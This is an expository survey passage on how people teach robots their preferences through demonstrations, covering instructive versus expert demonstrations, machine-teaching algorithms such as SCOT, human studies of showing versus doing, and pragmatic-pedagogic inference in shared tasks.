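They measured the robot's regret and two kinds of error in its estimate. One was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the behaviour predicted by the estimated weights differs from the behaviour predicted by the true ones. The other was the distance between the estimated and true rewards across the map. The 2016 paper shows the results only as a chart, but Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

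| Features | Measure | Expert | Instructive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 3 | KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 3 | Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 10 | Regret | 16.1 | 4.3 | 73% |
| 10 | KL divergence | 6.2 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 10 | Distance between rewards | 15.3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The instructive demonstrations did better than the expert demonstrations on every measure. The F statistic, which compares the variation due to the type of demonstration with the unexplained variation, was above 962 for each measure (p < .0001). With 3 features, the instructive demonstrations removed almost all of the regret.

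With 10 features, regret fell by almost three quarters even though the estimated rewards were only 13 per cent closer to the true ones, which shows again that regret depends only loosely on the distance between rewards. Across the whole experiment, the three measures were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's α, which gauges consistency, was .47), so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed each one separately.

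The instructive policy had a larger advantage with 3 features than with 10, as measured by both the KL divergence and the distance between rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that fewer features are easier to teach. The instructive policy reduced regret by about the same amount in both cases, 11.1 with 3 features and 11.8 with 10, though more regret remained with 10 features.

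### What limits the evidence

These are large effects, but the experiment's setup favours the instructive policy. The human was a program that knew its own weights exactly, knew how the robot would learn from it, and could calculate φ_θ. One reviewer of the conference paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that it had no experiment with real data. The results show how much a teacher could gain by following the rule, but not whether people teach this way.

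Because η was tuned, it is also unsurprising that instructive demonstrations did better than expert ones, and the size of the improvement is more informative than the fact that there was one. Expert behaviour is the special case η = 0, so tuning could have chosen a value close to zero if expert demonstrations had worked best on the sample cases.

Regret in this experiment covers only the robot's half of the task and leaves out the reward that the human gave up to teach, so lower regret doesn't directly show that the pair earned more in total. In the tray example, a measure that counted only the robot's later choices would miss the 0.5 that she lost by carrying tray b. The reduction in regret of more than 11 in the experiment may well be larger than the reward lost during the demonstrations, but neither the 2016 paper nor the thesis reports that loss.

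Another reviewer asked whether the result arises because the human gives only one demonstration. The tray example suggests that this is part of the explanation. If a noisy expert with β = 1 carried many trays, her average counts would approach (1.32, 0.68), and the robot would learn how strongly she preferred coffee without deliberate teaching. But an exact expert would carry tray a every time, so the robot's estimate would stay at (1, −1) however often it watched.

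The expert in the experiment acted without noise, but a maximum-entropy robot assumes a noisy demonstrator. Some of the benefit of the instructive demonstration may therefore come from correcting this mismatch, because its feature counts are closer to those the robot expects from a noisy person. Comparing it with several demonstrations from a noisy expert would help separate this effect from the benefit of teaching.

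### How rational the robot assumes she is

The teacher's target depends on the rationality parameter β that the robot assumes, because φ_θ depends on β. In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the assumed β and measured the regret when the human used the instructive rule. Regret was lowest at an intermediate β. They attribute this to the difficulty, described earlier, of telling different weights apart when β is very low or very high.

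The next table applies this to the trays for three people who value coffee differently and don't care about tea. For each person, it gives the number of coffees the robot expects from them and the tray the rule selects at η = 1.

| True weights | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | 1.00, tray b | 1.16, tray b | 1.99, tray a |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.00, tray b | 1.32, tray b | 2.00, tray a |
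| (1, 0) | 1.01, tray b | 1.58, tray a | 2.00, tray a |

At β = 0.01, the rule gives all three people almost the same target, so they all carry tray b. At β = 20, they all carry tray a, so the robot can infer that they prefer coffee, but not by how much. The person with the strongest preference carries a different tray from the others only at β = 1.

Departing from expert behaviour is also risky for her if the robot assumes a high β. For a person with weights (0.5, 0), the robot assigns a probability of about 31 per cent to carrying tray b at β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 at β = 20. If she carries tray b to show that her preference is mild, a robot that assumes she is almost perfectly rational will treat her choice as very strong evidence against her true weights.

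Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, prove a general version of this result. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the robot's model assigns to that choice under her true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. They study mistakes, but the result applies equally when a person gives up reward deliberately.

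In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, people gave feedback in grid worlds where each colour of cell had its own reward. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, so the researchers advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. In a small study with seven people, a robot that estimated β from each person's other demonstrations also did better than one that assumed β = 1. The controls in that study were slippery, which made good demonstrations hard to give.

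One argument for this advice relies on a flawed proof. Ghosal and colleagues claim that if a person always chooses optimally, her true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof omits the factor that makes the probabilities of her choices add up to one, and tray a is a counterexample to the claim. It is the best tray for a person with weights (0.5, 0), but at β = 1 the robot gives it a probability of 51 per cent under those weights and 87 per cent under (1, −1), so the wrong weights fit her choice better. The simulations don't depend on this proof.

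The advice to err on the low side is compatible with the finding that teaching works best at an intermediate β, because the people in the two simulations behave differently. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, people act the same way whatever β the robot assumes, so a robot that assumes a low β still sees informative behaviour and only draws cautious conclusions from it. The simulated teacher in the 2016 follow-up adapts her demonstration to the β the robot assumes. If that β is very low, the rule leads her to show the robot something that almost anyone might have done.

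A person's actual noise level has a different effect from the level the robot assumes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different noise levels and gave the robot the correct β each time. In small random tasks with 64 possible reward functions, a robot that watched 30 steps by a noisy person with β = 10 inferred her reward better than one that watched an exact expert. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks, an exact expert's behavior reveals nothing about which of many rewards she has, while a noisy expert's choice probabilities identify her reward completely.

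For example, exact experts with weights (0.25, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) all carry tray a every time. Noisy experts with the same weights and β = 1 carry it about 42, 51 and 67 per cent of the time, so a robot that watches for long enough can tell the noisy experts apart. But a noisy expert also gives up reward. With weights (0.5, 0), she earns an average of 0.66 per tray instead of 1, and this average loss applies to every tray she carries, whereas a teacher who carries tray b gives up 0.5 once.

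## Choosing the most informative expert demonstrations

Unlike someone who follows the instructive rule, a teacher can inform the robot without giving up any reward during the demonstration. She always acts optimally but chooses the situations in which the robot sees her act. This suits a literal robot because it calculates how probable her action was in the state she was in, regardless of why she was in that state.

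Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, start from the linear inequalities that an exact expert's choices place on her reward weights. Each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. They measure the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of the weights that satisfy every inequality, which they estimate by drawing weights at random from a box and counting how many satisfy them all. Their algorithm looks for the starting state whose demonstration shrinks this volume most, adds that demonstration, and repeats. If the expert's policy has no randomness, a standard result on greedy search guarantees that the chosen demonstrations remove at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove.

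On one of their maps, dark ground carries a larger penalty than light ground, and the algorithm needs only one demonstration, which starts where the short dark route and the long light route are almost equally good. The expert's choice of the long route shows how bad dark ground must be, whereas a trip with only one sensible route would show very little. Learners given optimal trips from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to perform as well on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

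Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to teach one of the tasks online. Each person picked the starting squares and a program filled in the optimal path, so the paths contained no mistakes. Only 5 of the 40 people who received no advice chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read that a path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The advice reduced the average remaining volume in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only for the map with costly dark ground. There the volume fell from 0.54 to 0.30, while the algorithm achieved 0.0006. Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most, and others started too close to the goal.

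### Covering the constraints

Volume can be a misleading measure of what the learner knows. Suppose two actions are equally good in some state and the expert demonstrates both. The learner then has the same inequality in both directions, so the weights must lie exactly on a plane. A plane has no volume, so the algorithm stops, even though the weights could be anywhere on it. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by choosing demonstrations that imply a particular list of constraints. Their method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

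1. Find the optimal policy for the true weights, and its expected feature counts after each action in each state.
2. Write an inequality for every optimal action and every alternative to it. Together, these describe all the weights for which the policy is optimal, known as its behavioural equivalence class.
3. Drop each inequality that the others already imply, using a linear program to check.
4. Generate optimal demonstrations from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one supplies.
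5. Add the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities, and repeat until none is missing.

One of their examples is a grid with two rows of three cells. The goal is the top-left cell, the top-middle cell is grey, and the rest are white. Let w be the weight of a white cell and g the weight of the grey one, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From the top right, the expert can cut through the grey cell or go round it along the bottom row. Going round is at least as good if

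w(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w + γg + γ²w

which simplifies to g ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w = 2.539w. The detour replaces one grey cell with three white ones, so without discounting the grey cell would have to be at least three times as bad as a white one. Working through the other states in the same way gives four different inequalities:

| Starting cell | Her route | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up | w ≤ 0 |
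| Bottom middle or bottom right | Left along the bottom row, then up | w ≤ 0, g ≤ w |
| Top middle (grey) | Left | w ≤ 0, g ≤ 0.1w |
| Top right | Round the grey cell | w ≤ 0, g ≤ w, g ≤ 2.539w |

The inequalities w ≤ 0 and g ≤ 2.539w imply the other two, so SCOT drops those. One demonstration from the top right supplies both of the remaining inequalities. A demonstration from the bottom middle would not be enough, because an expert with w = −1 and g = −2 would take the same path from there as an expert with w = −1 and g = −4. From the top right, only the expert with g = −2 would cut through the grey cell.

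Brown and Niekum compared several ways of choosing demonstrations on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action, and a Bayesian learner inferred the reward weights from the chosen demonstrations.

| Method | Actions shown | States where the learner acts wrongly | Reward lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 seconds |
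| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| Random optimal actions | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | None |

The volume method did badly partly because it stopped too early and showed half as many actions as SCOT. Comparing SCOT with random actions is fairer, since the learner saw about the same number of actions in both cases. SCOT prevented most of the learner's errors, but those errors had reduced reward only slightly.

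Brown and Niekum also state that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible set of demonstrations. That factor actually applies to the number of constraints a greedy search covers with a fixed number of demonstrations. To cover every constraint, a greedy search can need more demonstrations than the minimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

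SCOT needs the true weights, so a robot can't use it to choose its questions, but researchers can use it to judge those questions. On 100 random grids, a robot that asked about states where its current plan risked a large loss came close to SCOT's performance. Asking about the states where it was least sure of the right action eventually worked no better than asking at random.

A robot can learn more from informative demonstrations if it knows that a teacher chose them to be informative. Brown and Niekum's version of Bayesian IRL lowers the probability of any reward weights for which a good teacher would have shown something more informative. It learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL in a simulated ball-sorting task. However, SCOT supplied the demonstrations, so the teacher taught exactly as the robot assumed. People in Cakmak and Lopes's study rarely taught that well without guidance.

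### Teaching in more than one place

The demonstration from the top right shows the robot how to act everywhere in that grid, but it doesn't determine the weights. The grey cell could be three times as bad as a white one or 300 times as bad. If a later detour is ten white cells long, the robot won't be able to determine whether to take it.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that some ambiguity about the reward weights can remain even if the teacher ranks every pair of trajectories in one environment. If some combination of features has the same value in all of those trajectories, no feedback from that environment can reveal how much the reward depends on it, though it may matter in other environments. Their method therefore extends SCOT to several environments. It first picks environments that can provide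 new constraints on the weights, then picks the feedback to give in each.

The experiments used two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each kind and 10 layouts kept back for testing. With feedback selected by the method, the learner's regret on the test layouts was zero or close to it, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left some regret in every case. The simulated teacher knew the true weights and made no mistakes, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

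Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. In one small grid, five demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than five comparisons between pairs of trajectories, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the weights further than demonstrations do, if they include at least one ranking that the demonstrations don't imply. For example, a comparison can reveal which of two poor options an expert prefers, which her demonstrations never show.

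### Adapting to the learner

SCOT fixes its demonstrations in advance, whereas in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), the teacher watches the learner's progress and chooses each demonstration accordingly. If she knows how the learner updates its weights, she can pick the optimal trip that moves those weights closest to a target. The number of demonstrations she needs to bring the learner's reward within ε of her own grows only with log(1/ε). The proof requires that the available trips push the learner in nearly the right direction each time, and that the learner's reward function can represent the task well enough.

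A teacher who doesn't know the learner's algorithm can test the learner and then demonstrate the trip on which its reward differs most from hers. In a driving simulator, choosing demonstrations this way usually worked much better than choosing them at random. It failed when the teacher liked to drive in the carpool lane unless police were present. The learner gave separate weights to the lane and the police, so it couldn't represent a penalty for the combination. The teacher kept demonstrating that lane, but the learner made no progress on it and performed worse overall than with random demonstrations.

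### When the robot lacks a feature

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, consider a learner that matches feature counts but can't see everything the teacher cares about. If the true features of a state are φ(s), the learner sees Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may leave some features out or blend them together. A change v in the feature counts is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. Haug and colleagues scale the true weights θ to length 1 and define the teaching risk as

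ρ(A; θ) = the maximum of θ·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk is 0 if no invisible change matters to the teacher, and 1 if only invisible changes do. When the learner matches all the counts it can see, any remaining difference between its counts and hers is invisible. The definition then gives a bound on the difference in reward:

|θ·(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| ≤ ρ(A; θ) × ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖

where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_L is the learner's. If the visible counts match only to within ε, the bound becomes ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; θ)D. D is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change at right angles to all the invisible ones.

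Suppose that in the kitchen with the sleeping baby, a minute of waiting has a weight of −0.6 and running the noisy grinder has a weight of −0.8. The person takes five minutes and grinds by hand, so her counts are (5, 0). A robot that can see only minutes has a teaching risk of 0.8. It can match her five minutes by using the electric grinder and then standing still, which gives counts of (5, 1). The distance between the counts is 1, and she loses 0.8 in reward, the most the bound allows.

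When the learner can't recognise some features, an optimal demonstration can even be the wrong one to give. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The expert goes right and moves back and forth between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. A learner that goes left and moves between the first two cells visits the middle cell just as often, so it matches the expert on everything it can recognise but averages −0.75. If the expert instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, she averages only 0.25, but a learner that makes the mirror-image mistake now averages −0.25.

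As a remedy, Haug and colleagues propose teaching features as well as behaviour. The teacher might install a sensor on a robot or tell a human learner what to look out for, which adds a row to A. She could reduce the risk to zero by teaching the reward itself as a feature, but Haug and colleagues assume that she must choose from a fixed list. Their algorithm picks the feature that lowers the risk most. In 100 simulated grids with 70 teachable features, it did better than choosing features at random. It did almost as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature, which took much more computation.

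Learners with a high teaching risk often performed well anyway, so the bound is pessimistic. In practice, the harder problem is that the teacher has to know what the learner can't perceive. A teacher who assumes that her robot can hear the grinder has no reason to mention the noise.

A learner that sees every feature may still be unable or unwilling to copy the demonstration. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a star is worth 1 and a plus sign 0.9, but the learner must avoid certain cells. Suppose the expert collects ten stars, while the learner can collect at most one star, nine plus signs, or a mixture of the two. If the learner matches her feature counts as closely as it can, it collects one star and earns 1. If she had demonstrated collecting nine plus signs, it would have earned 8.1. A teacher who knows the learner's limits should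 therefore demonstrate the best policy within them.

### Teaching as the goal

Brown and Niekum's teacher minimises the number of demonstrations while keeping the learner's later loss below a limit. She ignores the reward she gives up while demonstrating, though Brown and Niekum note that the method could penalise expensive or dangerous demonstrations more heavily. In a CIRL game, she would teach only to the extent that teaching raised her total reward.

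In the six-cell grid with w = −1 and g = −4, a trip from the bottom middle earns the person −2.71 and a trip from the top right earns her −4.10, so the more informative demonstration earns her 1.39 less. Suppose that without it the robot would cut through the grey cell whenever it started at the top right, earning −5.41 instead of −4.10. The demonstration then increases her reward by 1.31 on each such trip. Ignoring discounting between trips, it is worth giving only if the robot will make the trip more than once. SCOT selects the demonstration however often the robot will start there, even if it never will.

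Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Cakmak and Lopes's method as an approximate strategy for the human in a CIRL game, which greedily reduces the robot's uncertainty. But in the office game, the person with θ = 0.49 should make one of each item, which a teacher limited to expert behaviour can't do. Choosing where to start can't help her either, because that game has only one starting state.

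## How people act when they know a learner is watching

The simulated teachers described so far knew exactly how the robot learned, but people rarely know this. Ho and colleagues (2016) compared their teaching model's predictions with what people did when asked either to do a task or to show it to a partner.

### A model of showing

The model has three steps:

1. **Doing.** A person with reward function R follows the noisy-expert rule, which gives each trajectory a probability P_doing(τ | R).
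2. **Observing.** The observer assumes that she is simply doing the task, starts with equal belief in every candidate reward function, and applies Bayes' rule. P_observing(R | τ) is therefore P_doing(τ | R) divided by the sum of P_doing(τ | R′) over all the candidates R′.
3. **Showing.** The teacher anticipates this inference and favours trajectories that lead the observer to the true reward function:

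P_showing(τ | R) ∝ P_observing(R | τ)^α

The number α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours convincing trajectories. At α = 0 she chooses at random, at α = 1 she chooses each trajectory in proportion to how convincing it is, and at a very high α she always picks the most convincing one.

Suppose somebody wants to reach the left of two cupboards. She can walk left and then forward, or forward up the middle and then left. The routes are equally long, so if she is only trying to get there, she takes each half the time. A person who wanted the right cupboard would reach the left one only by mistake, say 1 per cent of the time by the outer route and 4 per cent by the middle route, which begins the same way as a route to the right cupboard. An observer who initially thinks both cupboards are equally likely is 98 per cent sure of the left cupboard after seeing the outer route (0.5/0.51) and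 93 per cent sure after seeing the middle route (0.5/0.54).

Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher in a small grid like this is more likely to take the outer route, but how much more likely depends on α. With these numbers and α = 1, she takes the outer route 49 per cent of the time and the middle one 46 per cent. At α = 20, she takes the outer route 76 per cent of the time and the middle one 24 per cent.

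### Routes to a goal

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed the results of 59. Each round, the researchers told participants which goal held the reward. Participants in the doing group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. Those in the showing group read the instruction "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their routes.

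People in the showing group more often took the route that distinguished their goal from the others, even though entering a goal already reveals a lot about where the reward is. For example, they went up and then right to reach a goal that they could also have reached by going right and then up. At first, the second route suited another goal just as well. Averaged over two of the goals, the showing group took the distinguishing route in 1.82 rounds per goal, compared with 1.05 in the doing group (p < .001).

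The paper describes these scores as out of 3, but it lists three rounds with one of these goals and only two with the other. If the list is right, the showing group took distinguishing routes in about 73 per cent of these rounds and the doing group in about 42 per cent. It would also explain why people took distinguishing routes more often for one goal (1.73) than for the other (1.15), since both scores are about 58 per cent of the rounds available.

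The model predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, in the lower right corner. But people in the showing group swerved more often on the way there, changing direction more than once in an average of 0.83 rounds, compared with 0.26 in the doing group (p = .03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal that they were heading directly for that goal. The researchers tested for this pattern only after noticing it in the routes, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had predicted.

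### Which tiles are safe

The second experiment is closer to inferring reward weights. Participants crossed a grid to a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles were worth 0 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants practised with all eight. Ho and colleagues then told them which colours were safe in each round and recorded their routes. They again recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58.

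Both groups earned points for their own routes. The showing group also expected to earn the points a partner would score on a different grid after watching them. Their position was much like the human's in the two-phase cooperative game. In the first experiment, the showing group's bonus depended only on the partner.

The doing group mostly took efficient routes. The showing group visited a wider variety of coloured tiles, with an average entropy of 0.50 compared with 0.39 in the doing group, and stayed on coloured tiles more once they had reached one (87 per cent of later visits compared with 82 per cent). They also revisited places more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. Some people looped repeatedly across the boundary between two safe colours.

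Looping is informative because a literal observer counts each repeated choice as new evidence. Suppose a person can step onto an orange tile or a white one, with no other reason to prefer either. If orange is safe, a doer picks it half the time. If stepping on it loses 2 points, a noisy expert with β = 1 picks it only 12 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with even odds is 81 per cent sure that orange is safe after seeing one step onto it. If the person goes back and makes the same choice twice more, and the observer learns nothing from the return steps, the observer becomes 99 per cent sure. If a doer had chosen white instead, the observer's belief that orange is safe would have fallen to 36 per cent, even though it is safe.

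The two groups didn't differ detectably in the points they won for themselves (p = .80), but the experiment gave them little reason to differ. Steps carried no penalty, so a person could wander over safe tiles for as long as she liked and still collect the full reward. The result shows that people will teach when it takes only time and effort, but not that they will give up reward to teach, as a person with θ = 0.49 should in the office game.

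Random behaviour could also produce long and varied routes, so Ho and colleagues fitted both the showing model and an ordinary noisy planner to the data. The showing model fitted the showing group better, even though the planner's noise level was free to rise, while the planner fitted the doing group better. For five of the eight reward functions, the best-fitting α for the showing group was only 1, so people favoured informative routes but did not consistently choose the most informative one.

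### What an ordinary algorithm learned

Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that searches for the weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable. It treats every route as an attempt to do the task, not to teach it. Its weights were still closer to the true ones when the routes were meant to teach, whether they came from people or from the models. People's efforts to teach can therefore help even a robot that has no model of teaching.

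The setup made this easier because the researchers did not let the algorithm assign a positive weight to anything except the goal. A literal robot would normally take repeated visits to orange tiles as a sign that the person likes orange, but here the highest weight it could give orange was zero, the true value for a safe tile. Without this limit, the advantage of showing might have been smaller. Routes with loops also contain more actions, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra data.

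Human observers learned more from showing too. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, reused all 464 demonstrations from the second experiment. Each observer watched one demonstration and judged whether each colour was safe. The researchers told half of the observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to teach them. The demonstrator's behaviour mattered more than the observer's beliefs about her intentions. Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while knowing about the attempt to teach multiplied them by 1.14. If an observer would otherwise have been right 75 per cent of the time, the first factor would raise that to about 82 per cent and the second to about 77 per cent.

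These studies share several limitations. The grids were small, the researchers told the demonstrators the reward function, and the demonstrators believed the learner was another person. Every group that knew a learner was watching was also asked to teach, so the results can't show how often people teach unprompted.

### Taking risks to teach

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would still teach when they could lose points by doing so. Its first pair of experiments has the same design and numbers as the studies of coloured tiles, and it describes the 2016 and 2018 papers as preliminary versions. The first pair's results are therefore not an independent replication, but the second pair of experiments is new.

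Eighty people crossed grids to reach a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. The jumpers were strong in some rounds, working three quarters of the time, and weak in others, working a quarter of the time. The researchers told everyone which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell from their route if the jumpers were strong or weak.

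The showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky, meaning that it could end on a red tile, were about 2.7 times as high. A jump at a red tile from a strong jumper has a one in four chance of landing on it, an expected loss of 2.5 points. But whether the partner answers correctly makes a difference of 100 points, so the risk is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

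A risky jump is informative even if it fails, because few people would try it unless they expected it to work. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher whose observer learned only from how often jumps succeeded, and this teacher made more jumps but not more risky ones. A teacher whose observer also reasoned about the teacher's intentions made more of both, as people did. In a follow-up with 320 observers, demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.3. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach made no detectable difference this time.

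This is better evidence than the coloured tiles that people will accept a cost to teach, although what they taught was how the tiles worked and not what they valued. It also suits the later model of Ho and colleagues from 2018, which Ho and colleagues developed further in 2020. In the 2018 version, the teacher's reward at each step is

task reward + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true task)

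where κ is how much she values being understood. Unlike the 2016 model, this one lets her weigh a clearer lesson against lost points, much as the human in a CIRL game does.

### Teaching robots

People who teach robots face problems that the grid experiments left out. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied demonstrations by 40 participants in a public space and found that non-experts' departures from optimal behaviour were systematic rather than random. A robot therefore can't assume that a consistent detour is meant to teach it something, since the detour may be a common mistake.

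A person may also know everything she wants to teach and still fail to show it. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. Each person gave three demonstrations per task to supplement an earlier set that had neglected one of these features. The researchers inferred linear reward weights using maximum-entropy IRL and scored the robot's choices on a normalised scale.

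When people got no further guidance, their new demonstrations slightly lowered the score, by 0.018 on average. The score also fell, by 0.016, when they watched the robot act on its current weights. When the robot named the neglected feature, the score rose by 0.021. People then reported concentrating on that feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features.

Most of this improvement depended on the robot giving more weight to what the new demonstrations showed about the feature it had named. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Directing a person's attention seems to help mainly because the robot can then take into account what she was attending to when it interprets her demonstrations.

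Other feedback can change where people demonstrate. In *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025), also with 12 participants, people usually demonstrated where the robot had failed. When a display showed them where outcomes had differed most from the robot's predictions, they demonstrated there instead. A follow-up simulation found that diverse and widespread demonstrations had a significant effect on how well the robot learned.

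People might not demonstrate at all if they can choose how to help a robot learn. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included five kinds of help: demonstrations, praise or punishment, corrections, information about the task, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. Nobody taught a robot in this study, so it shows what people say they would do.

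Training can make people much better teachers. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices record demonstrations by moving objects by hand while a headset showed them a virtual gripper. Half practised with visual cues for the path, grip and speed, and the other half practised the same amount without cues. Each then gave 30 new demonstrations of a task, all without cues, and the researchers trained a fresh robot policy on them.

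| Task | Robot's success, trained teachers | Robot's success, untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in order, after practice | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
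| Grasping five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

All the demonstrations completed their task, including those by the untrained teachers. Ninety rounds of practice without cues didn't make the untrained group's lifting demonstrations noticeably more useful to the robot. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which guidance also helped novices who gave only eight demonstrations. The robot's learning performance improved by 89 per cent on the skill they had practised and by 70 per cent on skills they hadn't.

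The cues in the 2026 study taught people to be consistent because the robot learned to imitate actions and did not infer a reward. In simulation, it grasped successfully 87.5 per cent of the time after consistent demonstrations, but at most 10 per cent of the time when the path, grip or timing varied between demonstrations. The people who looped over coloured tiles gave an IRL algorithm useful evidence about what was safe, but such varied demonstrations could teach this robot poorly. Sun and colleagues tested only one learning method on one robot, with cues designed by experts, so the same training might not suit a robot that infers reward weights.

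## Actions taken while human and robot work together

A person who demonstrates a task and then leaves has to fit everything the robot needs into the demonstration. If she and the robot share the task, she can see what it does next and act again. Her actions keep giving the robot evidence about the reward weights θ, so it may do better by keeping its options open than by planning for the average θ, though it also has to act before it is sure of the weights.

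### When waiting means soup

In principle, the human has to think about what the robot believes, the robot has to think about what she thinks it believes, and so on without end. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) stop this regress by looking for a way for the human to act and a way for the robot to interpret her actions, each suited to the other.

Their human is a noisy chooser, much like the noisy expert, but she also values an action for its effect on the robot. If b is the robot's belief and a^R is the action she has just seen it begin, she chooses a^H with probability

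π(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect from then on. The robot updates its belief with the same probabilities:

b′(θ) ∝ π(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) × b(θ)

The two formulas depend on each other. Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on its new belief b′. That belief depends on how likely each kind of person was to take the action, which in turn depends on Q. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium solves both formulas at once. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the end of the task, with the robot always taking the action with the highest expected Q.

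In one example, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both meals include toasted bread. Soup also includes puréed tomatoes but no spinach, while salad includes chopped tomatoes and spinach. Only the robot can toast or purée. On her second turn, the human does nothing.

The human in this example acts the same way with the literal and pragmatic robots. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew her recipe. Under that assumption, she might wait even if she wanted salad, leaving the robot to add the spinach, so the robot learns too little from her waiting and never makes the soup. The pragmatic robot assumes that she knows it is unsure of her recipe. It expects that she would have added the spinach herself if she wanted salad, so when she waits, it concludes that she wants soup.

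A simplified version shows how the two formulas fit together. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the human wants salad rather than soup, and she can add spinach or wait. The robot then finishes whichever meal it thinks more likely, and the right meal is worth 1. With β = 5, the literal robot expects a salad lover to wait half the time and a soup lover to wait 99 per cent of the time. If she waits, its belief in soup rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so it still makes salad.

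Now suppose the robot responds to waiting by making soup. A salad lover who waits would not get her salad, so she waits only 0.7 per cent of the time, while a soup lover waits 99.3 per cent of the time. A robot that takes these rates into account is 97 per cent sure that a person who waits wants soup. Making soup is then the right response to waiting, so the human's policy and the robot's are consistent with each other.

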